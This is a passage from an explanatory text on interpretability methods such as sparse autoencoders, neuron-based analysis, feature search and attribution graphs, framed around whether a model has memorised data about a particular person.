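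Many newer autoencoders don't use the kind of penalty in the toy example. A BatchTopK autoencoder instead keeps only the strongest feature values across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero, which avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains several nested dictionaries, each of which has to rebuild the activation on its own. This helps keep general concepts whole in the smaller dictionaries.

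### What a feature page displays

A dictionary is only a very large table of numbers, so researchers build a page for each feature. A typical page on Neuronpedia describes a feature at layer 8 of a small model. The feature has an activation density of 0.026%, meaning it was active on about one token in 3,800 in a public collection of web text.

The page also lists the output tokens whose scores the feature raises most, including "cleaner", "linen", "clean" and "ashore". The feature may well be active on forms of the word "wash", and the list contains words that could follow, as in "washed ashore". Someone who read the list as a description of the feature's input would therefore be slightly wrong.

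The example texts usually take up most of the page. Templeton and colleagues ran a large collection of texts through the model and displayed passages from the 20 that activated each feature most strongly. The colouring shows how active the feature was on each token, from white for inactive to deep orange for the strongest activation. It does not indicate whether a statement is true or how confident the model is in it.

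Showing only the strongest examples can make a feature look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% of those where it was very active. A faint orange tint on Verhoeck's name would therefore be poor evidence that the feature's label applies to her. Good feature pages include random examples from the whole range of activation strengths.

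An inactive feature can also be misleading. The Arabic feature was often inactive on the prefix "al-", but a different feature for Arabic script was active in exactly those places, so the dictionary represented Arabic script with two features.

Another language model writes most of the labels. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program collects the texts on which a feature is active and asks a language model what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues tested such labels by asking a model to judge, from the label alone, whether a feature would make a given token more likely to come next. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would score 50%. A label is therefore a useful guess about a feature, including when it names a person, such as "Donald Trump".

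### Maps of similar features

Researchers also arrange features on maps, with related ones close together. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two features:

similarity = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ × ‖d₂‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In the toy dictionary, the medicine and Belgium directions have a similarity of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

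Templeton and colleagues found that the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist regions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Anthropic's announcement also lists a feature for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, among the bridge feature's neighbours.

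Such a map shows which features have similar directions, not what the model knows about Newsom. Similarity of direction does not show how two things are related, or that the model would output one when given the other. A model can also reliably give Trump's date of birth without having a feature for that date near a feature for Trump.

Two-dimensional maps of features need extra caution. Hussein and colleagues used a program called UMAP to draw all 16,384 features of a dictionary from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of dictionaries for its Gemma models. UMAP is designed to keep close neighbours together, but flattening thousands of dimensions into two always distorts distances. The cluster names also need caution because a language model wrote them.

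The number of features on a map depends on the size of the dictionary. One of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained has more than a hundred features mainly active on the word "the", each in a different context. The smallest Claude dictionary had one San Francisco feature, which split into two and then eleven more specific features in the larger dictionaries. Claude had stored no more information about San Francisco, since its weights were the same each time. For the same reason, the number of features about a person does not measure how much a model has memorised about her.

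### Where the example texts come from

Anyone who browses feature pages for long will come across strangers' contact details. One of the Claude features was active on Los Angeles area codes, so its top examples contain telephone numbers. The model did not produce these numbers, although they look very much like data that researchers have extracted from its memory.

To make the page, researchers run a collection of texts through the model and record the activations. The encoder turns these into feature values, and a program saves the passages with the highest values, so all the words shown come from the collection. Templeton and colleagues took their text examples from the Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research datasets, rather than from Anthropic's own training data.

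Suppose Verhoeck got a new mobile number yesterday and put it on her clinic's website. If a researcher ran that page through a model trained last year, the number could become the top example for a feature about Belgian telephone numbers, even though the model could not have memorised it. An older number might have been in the training data, because developers often train on the same public collections that researchers use to find examples, but its presence there would not show that the model had memorised it.

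A name can also come from the model's own output. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude working code and forced a feature for coding errors to a high value, the model generated a false error message that included a real person's name, which they redacted. The output tests are needed to determine whether the model had memorised the name, because a name by itself is often easy to produce by chance.

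A feature's page can be readable even if the model never learned the concept. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

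As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the new features were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. This suggests that the more complex features from the original model reflected something it had learned. But a feature that is active only on one token of a surname is weak evidence of learning, because a shuffled model can have one too.

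### Choices that change the dictionary

The features in a dictionary depend partly on which layer of the model it is built from, a choice that has little to do with the person someone wants to look up. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected abstract concepts there, but for some prompts they found mostly features of the input or output. They suspect the interesting computation happened at other layers. A search for Verhoeck's number at one layer could fail for the same reason.

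A dictionary's features also depend on the text used to train it. The Claude dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, with no conversations in the format users see. Many of the Gemma features are about programming, which Hussein and colleagues think likely reflects the training data. A dictionary trained mostly on English web pages and code would be a poor choice for finding memorised data about a person whose name appears on Dutch staff lists.

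Researchers can train a transcoder instead of an autoencoder. Both use a few active features, but a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, while an autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives. A transcoder's features therefore describe a step of the computation rather than a state at one point, which makes them useful for attribution graphs.

There is no correct dictionary to compare the result with. Templeton and colleagues admit that the loss is only a proxy for how well people can interpret the features. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, relays the complaint that training sparse autoencoders is more art than science. Still, the results are not arbitrary. Bricken and colleagues trained two models from different random starting points and found an Arabic feature in each, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activations. There is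 much less reason to expect such agreement for a person mentioned on forty web pages than for a whole script.

Some researchers prefer to build models that need no dictionary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes models trained so that each neuron has only a few connections. For a given level of performance, the part of the model needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model, and many of its neurons corresponded to simple concepts. This does not help with an existing commercial model, because its developer would have to train a new one.

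### The argument for going back to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. He re-examined an early image model whose messy neurons had helped convince researchers of superposition, and attributed the messiness to the model's architecture and the weak tools of the time rather than to superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function.

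One of Cammarata's examples is a Donald Trump neuron that also activates, more weakly, for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on which weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

His colleagues supplied more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, known as experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

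Random text is an easy comparison, however. A description that distinguishes passages about Verhoeck from random web pages might still not distinguish them from passages about other physiotherapists in Ghent. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

The replies came within weeks. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used and proposed tests on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the sparsity figures came from one model, and measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in error at 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from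 about 14,000 to about 286,000.

That number is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read an answer neuron by neuron, because it shows that even a small share of a large model's neurons can be far too many to inspect by hand. It is not directly comparable to the 300 features per token in the Claude dictionaries, which cover one point in the model and leave part of the activation unexplained. It also does not refute the claim that individual neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai plans to test that claim separately.

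*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) mostly supports Goodfire's side. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. In a companion post, they report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

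Neurons would have an advantage in an audit because they are part of the model, so two auditors would examine the same ones, whereas two dictionaries may contain different features. Using neurons also leaves no reconstruction residual. However, few existing tools work with neurons, and even readable neurons would not divide the model into separate records for each person. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when that neuron is active does not mention the name.

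## Searching the dictionary for a person

Whether auditors work with features or neurons, they have to find the few that concern a particular person. The largest Claude dictionary has about 12 million working features. Reading every feature page, at ten seconds each, would take almost four years without a break. Researchers therefore run text containing the person's name through the model and look at which features become active.

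### From a name to a short list

Templeton and colleagues searched mainly with short, targeted prompts. Applied to a person, their method has four steps:

1. Write a prompt that ends with the person's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and run it through the model.
2. List the features that are most active on the last token, which is the first one whose activation can reflect the whole name.
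3. Keep the features that are active on several different prompts about the person, and drop those that are also active on contrasting prompts about other people.
4. Read the labels and example texts of the remaining features and judge whether any of them is about this person in particular.

Step 3 is necessary because a name activates many features besides any for the person it belongs to. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature in the largest Claude dictionary was for that bridge. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of other bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A search for Tamsin Verhoeck might bring up features for Flemish surnames, physiotherapy or the end of a name.

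The contrasting prompts have to be close to the original. If an auditor compares "The Ghent physiotherapist Tamsin Verhoeck" with "The president Barack Obama", features for Belgium and medicine will pass the filter and may look like features for Verhoeck. An invented physiotherapist from Ghent with a Flemish surname is a much better contrast.

Step 4 requires judgement, and whether a person is counted as having a feature can depend on one word in a description written by a language model. To test how completely their dictionaries covered various concepts, Templeton and colleagues took the five most active features for each concept and had Claude describe what activated them. A human rater then decided whether a description singled out the concept. A feature described as "Mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have counted as a Feynman feature, but the same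 description with "especially Richard Feynman" would just barely have passed.

### What the search finds for famous people

The search can work very well for well-known people. Templeton and colleagues show person features (features active mainly on text about one individual) for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. All six come from the middle-sized dictionary, which has about 2.7 million working features.

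These features probably respond to more than a surname. The example texts for Earhart include a passage about a woman who disappeared while trying to fly around the world in 1937, and those for Franklin mention the X-ray image that helped reveal the structure of DNA.

The six examples came from browsing the dictionaries by hand. They show that person features exist, but not what share of famous people have one.

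An auditor can also more easily check that a feature is active only on text about a person than that it is active on all such text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) calls the first property specificity and the second sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, the company's researchers had Claude search 160,000 snippets of text, about 20 million tokens, for passages relevant to four concepts. They could not complete the test for the Golden Gate Bridge because the snippets contained too few passages about it. A random sample of that size would almost certainly contain nothing about Verhoeck, so an auditor would have to collect the test passages by searching for the name.

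Donald Trump should be an easy person to find in a feature dictionary. A feature for a person, such as one labelled "Donald Trump", supports the claim that the model's activations distinguish text about that person from other text. It doesn't show that the model has memorised a personal detail such as a date, because the feature consists only of a direction and a strength.

### Why most people have no feature

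The same method fails for many things a model demonstrably has information about. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined what decides whether a concept gets its own feature, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. It counted how often each concept's name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training text, and checked whether each dictionary had a feature for that concept. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, very rare ones did not, and between them the chance rose with frequency along an S-shaped curve.

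The curves for the three dictionaries almost coincided once the researchers allowed for the number of live features, meaning all but the dead ones. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Ignoring the "slightly", this gives a simple rule:

M ≈ T / N

- M is the number of mentions at which a concept has an even chance of its own feature.
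- T is the number of tokens in the training text.
- N is the number of live features in the dictionary.

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet's training set, so this calculation assumes 10 trillion tokens. Under the rule, dividing that by 12 million live features gives about 830,000 mentions. The measured threshold was slightly lower, so roughly 800,000 is a fair estimate.

Now suppose that Verhoeck's name occurs 50 times on her forty pages. The rule can be turned around to find the size of dictionary she would need:

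N ≈ T / M = 10 trillion / 50 = 200 billion live features

| Live features | Mentions needed for an even chance |
|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 3.7 million |
| 12 million | about 800,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 |
| 200 billion | 50 |

A dictionary of 200 billion live features would have almost 17,000 times as many as the largest Claude dictionary has. If each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, each feature needs 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights. The whole dictionary would then have about 1.6 quadrillion weights, about 200,000 times as many as a model with eight billion.

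There would also be too few examples to train the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of text needed to grow in proportion to the number of features, because they assume an autoencoder has to process each concept a certain number of times to learn it. If that number were 100, even the full training text would not be enough for Verhoeck without repetition, because it mentions her only 50 times.

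The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The training set may be larger or smaller than 10 trillion tokens. With the 15 trillion of the Llama 3 models, the threshold for 12 million features would be 1.25 million mentions.
- The relevant frequency may be the one in the dictionary's training text rather than the model's. The two collections were so similar for Claude that the researchers could not tell which one mattered.
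- Nobody measured the rule on people. The researchers chose single words with few other meanings, whereas a name has several parts and may belong to many people.
- The calculation for Verhoeck stretches the rule to frequencies thousands of times lower than the threshold of any dictionary they built.

The rule may be too strict for people. Rosalind Franklin has a feature in the dictionary with 2.7 million live features, for which the table gives a threshold of 3.7 million mentions, and her name probably does not occur that often in 10 trillion tokens. However, the threshold marks an even chance of having a feature, so a person with fewer mentions can still have one, and Franklin's feature also responds to passages about her work that do not name her. Even if the rule overstated the threshold a hundredfold, a person would still need about 8,000 mentions, and Verhoeck has 50.

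Most named people and things are in a similar position. In the corpus used for *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing models' knowledge to their training data, 99.7% of the entities fall outside the most frequently mentioned group. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the company's researcher Chris Olah wrote that Claude could say who he was, but that his team was "clearly a long ways from extracting" a feature for him. He described the note as closer to thoughts shared at a lab meeting than to a mature paper. Still, if a leading researcher in the field has no feature, a physiotherapist with forty web pages is very unlikely to have one.

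### Identifying a person without a person feature

A model may hold data about a person even if the dictionary has no feature for them, because several general features can together identify one thing. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, which together specify New York City.

A dictionary with 12 million features contains about 72 trillion pairs of features, or several thousand for every living person. Most of those pairs would make no sense, but up to 300 features are active on a typical token, so a model can also use much larger combinations.

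The best demonstration that a person feature can be a combination of other concepts comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They started with a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of these features, instead of on activations, to rebuild each direction from a set of 2,304 components. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

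Their explanation is that the penalty on active features favours single features that represent combinations. A small dictionary may have one feature for blue and another for square, and both have to be active to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary has room for a "blue square" feature, so only one has to be active. On this account, a famous person gets a feature when the dictionary has room for one, but the model's activations contain the same information as a mixture even when the dictionary is too small.

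The decomposition explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may lie in the rest. Given the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the other four were random features, which made the test much easier than telling Einstein from Max Planck.

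An auditor could run only the words "Tamsin Verhoeck" through the model and check whether features for physiotherapy, Ghent or running become active. This is likely to be more useful than looking for a feature labelled with her name. The prompt must not mention any of these topics, since a physiotherapy feature will be active on the word "physiotherapist". The auditor should then repeat the test with a few hundred invented names that combine English first names with Flemish surnames. If a Ghent feature is active on many of them, Verhoeck's surname alone probably explains why it is active on her name. If the physiotherapy feature is active only on Verhoeck's name, that is some evidence that the model associates her with physiotherapy.

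Even a clear result would be about her profession, not her telephone number. No general feature represents a particular sequence of eight digits, and a combination of features for single digits would also have to represent the order of the digits.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The information may also be in the reconstruction residual, the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. A search through features misses anything there, because the residual has no features, labels or example texts.

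Leask and colleagues show how a missing feature ends up in the residual. They compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. The larger one had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the smaller one had nothing similar. On text where that feature was active, reconstruction error was higher than elsewhere by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. Part of what the model computed for "make sure" was therefore in the smaller dictionary's residual. The same pattern held on average for 657 features that the smaller dictionary lacked.

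Olah compared the features that dictionaries miss to dark matter, which astronomers can detect only by its influence. He suggested that these missing features may include "memorization features" for specific pieces of training text, which would be extremely numerous and hardly ever active. Those would be the features most relevant to personal data. He also warned that features rarer than some threshold may be impossible to find in practice.

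*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measured how much of the residual a linear formula could predict from the original activation. Such a formula only multiplies the activation's numbers by fixed coefficients and adds them up. The study covered dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text.

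The formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the dictionary, which it could not have done if the residual were random noise. It also predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's size. The researchers conclude that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn large groups of directions, some of which would probably become ordinary features in a bigger dictionary.

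In the middle layers, the part of the residual that the linear formula could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features per token did not change. If this pattern continues, bigger dictionaries will never remove the residual completely. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on the predictable and unpredictable parts separately, the features from the unpredictable part were slightly harder to interpret.

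The residual matters because the model uses it. When Engels and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and then added back either part of the residual, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. An auditor can check the reconstruction error on a person's name before interpreting a search that finds nothing. If the error is unusually large, the dictionary is a poor guide to what the model computes about that person, and a somewhat larger one may be no better.

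### Evidence of training in the residual

None of these measurements shows that the residual contains anything about training data. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests this directly by checking whether a dictionary preserves the evidence that a document was used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of text).

The researchers ran documents through fine-tuned models and split each activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the residual. They then trained detectors on each part to distinguish documents in the fine-tuning set from other documents. This is membership inference using activations instead of output probabilities.

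In controlled experiments with Pythia models, the detectors did worse when they had only the reconstruction, and much of the lost signal was in the residual. Detectors trained on the residual beat those trained on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and dictionary tested, across six families of model architecture.

The researchers also checked whether other differences between the two groups of documents explained the pattern, but activation size, document length and the words used did not account for it. They then shuffled the labels that marked which documents had been in the training set, to test whether a detector could find the pattern by chance, and found that chance did not explain the result either.

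Some privacy methods suppress unwanted information by setting features to zero. This changes only what the dictionary represents, so evidence of the training data may remain detectable in the residual, which is a serious problem for these methods. For the same reason, finding no trace of a document among the features is weak evidence that the model retains none.

The result is less informative about what a model memorised in its main training. Fine-tuning comes last and often repeats a small set of documents several times, whereas a web page in the main training set is one among billions. The result would apply most directly if Verhoeck's clinic had fine-tuned a model on its own staff records.

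Not every detector finds such a signal. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained simple classifiers on activations from a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Depending on the layer, a problem from the training set scored higher than one from outside it in 30% to 55% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The range was about the same before the fine-tuning. A test based on the model's output probabilities reached 61%. The researchers think their sample may have been too small for the classifiers and draw no conclusions from them, but the result suggests that a detector may need a lot of labelled data. Someone asking about a single staff list does not have a large set of similar documents already known to be in or outside the training data.

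### Dictionaries trained on one domain

If a general dictionary has no room for rare concepts, an obvious remedy is to train one on narrower text. The frequency rule suggests this could help greatly, because a name that is extremely rare on the web may be fairly common in a small collection.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens in total. On average, these dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more of the variance in the activations than Google's general dictionaries for the same models. Their features were also more specific, such as infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the sense of taste. Features from a general dictionary active on similar text included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The medical dictionaries also left a smaller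 residual, and a linear formula could predict less of it, which suggests that they had learned many of the directions that general ones miss.

These are good results for medicine, but the features represent medical concepts, not patients or doctors. Such a dictionary would probably have excellent features for physiotherapy but none for a particular physiotherapist.

A method from *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) is easier to adapt to a person. They start with a small sample of text on a subject, retrieve similar text from a large collection, and continue training a general dictionary on what they retrieved. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. They then counted how many words had at least one feature that strongly raised their probability in the output. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare words, often physics terms,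 than one trained further on general text.

Searching for passages with a similar meaning worked better than searching for the same words, especially when the researchers tested the dictionary on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original sample made the dictionary better on similar text but worse on other physics text, which suggests that it was fitting the sample's format.

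An auditor could use Verhoeck's forty pages as the sample and retrieve text about clinics, running clubs and schools in Ghent. If this produced 14 million tokens in which her name occurred 50 times, the frequency rule would give a very different number:

N ≈ 14 million / 50 = 280,000 live features

That is achievable, since the smallest Claude dictionary already had about a million features. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for dictionaries of this kind, but the calculation makes a feature for Verhoeck seem plausible.

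Such a feature would be difficult to interpret. The auditor has put her name into the dictionary's training text, and the name's distinctive tokens produce distinctive activations, so the autoencoder could learn a feature for it even if the model had never been trained on a page about her.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example of how easily this can happen. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on a small model's activations for 2,000 prompts, all built from the same 16 first names. In these prompts, one person gives something to another, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature was much more active when that name belonged to the recipient than when it belonged to the giver. The features had to do with the name's role in the sentence. They did not depend on facts the model had memorised about anyone,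 because the prompts were not about real people.

A specialised dictionary therefore needs a made-up person as a control. The auditor could copy Verhoeck's pages, replace her name with an invented one of similar length and structure, and add the copies to the dictionary's training text. If the made-up person gets a feature just as readily, Verhoeck's feature is not evidence that the model was trained on her data. A difference would be more informative, particularly if it also appeared with other invented names.

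### Features for kinds of personal data

Many dictionaries also contain features for kinds of personal data, such as names, addresses or telephone numbers. These are much easier to find than a feature for one individual because such data is common.

Neuronpedia lists a feature for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, that GPT-4o mini labelled "specific personal information required for identification and account management". The output tokens whose scores it raises most include "surname", "date", "nationality", "nickname" and "address". The feature was active on 1.3% of the tokens in the sample, or about one in 75. By comparison, a name mentioned 50 times in 10 trillion tokens occurs once in every 200 billion.

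The feature would be active on any registration form, including a blank one, though its label might alarm someone reading it in an audit. It indicates that the model distinguishes text about personal details from other text, but it does not contain a surname or an address.

Companies can put such features to practical use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that it built in 2025 with the Japanese technology company Rakuten. Users of Rakuten's AI agents sometimes include personal information in their messages, and the company wanted to remove it before processing the messages further. The detector works as follows:

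1. A second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes the message alongside the main one.
2. A dictionary of 32,768 features, trained on English and Japanese web text, converts the activations at one layer into feature values.
3. For each token, a classifier uses these values to decide whether it belongs to a name, a postal address, a telephone number, an email address or none of these.

The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of personal items it finds with the share of its alerts that are correct, was 96%. The same Llama model scored 51% when the researchers prompted it to find the personal information. Rakuten deployed the detector.

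These two scores measure how well the detector recognised personal information, such as a telephone number or an address, that was already in the message. They don't show that looking inside a model reveals memorised data that prompting fails to bring out, because the detector didn't have to recover anything from the model's weights. Goodfire trained the classifier entirely on invented examples, to avoid using real customers' data. It can flag Verhoeck's mobile number in a message whether or not the model memorised it, and it would also flag a number that belongs to nobody.

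The evidence that this task requires a dictionary is mixed. On real messages, the classifier did better with feature values than with raw activations, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. But a smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, found exact matches as well as the classifier did, and it did better when partial matches counted.

An auditor could still use such a detector to scan thousands of sampled outputs and pick out everything that looks like a telephone number. Someone would then have to find out whether each number is real and whose it is, and test whether the model had memorised it.

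## Tracing the associations behind one answer

A search of the dictionary shows which features are active on a person's name, but up to 300 are active on a typical token, and many of them may have no effect on the answer. If a model outputs Tamsin Verhoeck's profession while a physiotherapy feature is active, the feature may have helped produce the answer or only accompanied it. Researchers use attribution to estimate how much each active feature contributed to a given output.

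### The attribution formula

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, known as a logit. Templeton and colleagues take the difference between the score of the answer and the score of an alternative, the baseline. The attribution of feature i is then:

attributionᵢ = fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

- fᵢ is the feature's value, or how active it is.
- dᵢ is the feature's direction.
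- g is the gradient of the score difference. It contains one number for each number in the activation, and each shows how quickly the difference grows as that part of the activation increases.

In the toy dictionary described earlier, the medicine feature has the direction (−0.6, 0.8) and a value of 5 on the word "physiotherapist". Suppose the model is about to output either "clinic" or "stadium", and g is (−0.1, 0.3). The attribution is 5 × (0.06 + 0.24) = 1.5, so switching the feature off should reduce the lead of "clinic" by about 1.5. Because scores are logarithmic, this would divide the odds of "clinic" over "stadium" by about 4.5. A feature whose direction is at right angles to g has an attribution of zero, however active it is.

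The attribution is an estimate because the gradient is only the slope at the current activation, and the model may respond differently as the feature approaches zero. Ablation measures the actual effect by setting the feature to zero and running the model again. Ablating each feature separately in a 20-token prompt with 300 active features per token takes 6,000 runs, whereas a single backward pass gives all the gradients. In the examples that Templeton and colleagues studied, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8.

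### The Kobe Bryant example

Their best-known example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". The researchers used "Albany", the model's most likely alternative, as the baseline.

The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the team he played for. The prompt does not mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so the link from Bryant to them must come from the model's weights.

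A search for the most active features would probably have missed these links. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. The ten features with the largest ablation effects included only three of the ten most active features, but eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

To check whether the features were relevant to the original question or just to Bryant in general, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, expecting "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. Attribution therefore gave different results for two questions about Bryant.

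Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baselines, they sometimes found features for trivia questions or geography in general, which may only have steered the model towards naming a city. The choice of baseline would matter just as much for Verhoeck. Comparing "Ghent" with "Antwerp" would help find features that led the model to choose one Flemish city over another, while comparing it with "the" would mostly find features that led it to name a city at all.

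### From a list of features to a graph

Attribution at one layer gives a list of features, but it does not show how one led to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing these connections as an attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for all the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is:

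ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁ is the list of feature values at layer 1, and D₁₃ is the table of weights that sets how those features contribute to layer 3. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, has 30 million features.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths through the graphs. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. But a graph can then skip steps that the original model takes.

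Substituting the predicted outputs for the real ones gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The researchers left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test did not include the easiest tokens.

Half is not enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement for one prompt at a time. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. They also freeze attention, the part of each layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, at its pattern from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

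With attention frozen, the inputs to each feature simply add up, and the strength of an arrow from a source s to a target t is:

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

The first factor is the source's activation. The second is a weight, fixed for that prompt, that depends on how well the source's output directions, after passing through the frozen attention, match the target's input direction.

A feature can also influence the answer through other features. To include these paths, the researchers ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the table of rescaled strengths, the total influence of each node on every other is:

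B = A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix A contains the direct arrows, A² contains the two-step paths, and higher powers contain the longer paths. If a feature for a person supplies 60% of the input to a basketball feature, and the basketball feature supplies half of the input to the answer, the path through basketball contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the person feature also supplies 10% of the answer's input directly, its total influence on the answer is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

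The program then removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, with a 20% drop in the share of behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may still remain, so a researcher groups related features by hand into what Anthropic calls supernodes. The simple diagrams in the published papers show these groups.

The research model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In the graph for this answer, one path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports, and the other ran from Jordan's name to features for basketball. Because the graph describes the corrected replacement, the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing either the Jordan group or the sport group greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but had less effect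 on the other group, which matched the graph.

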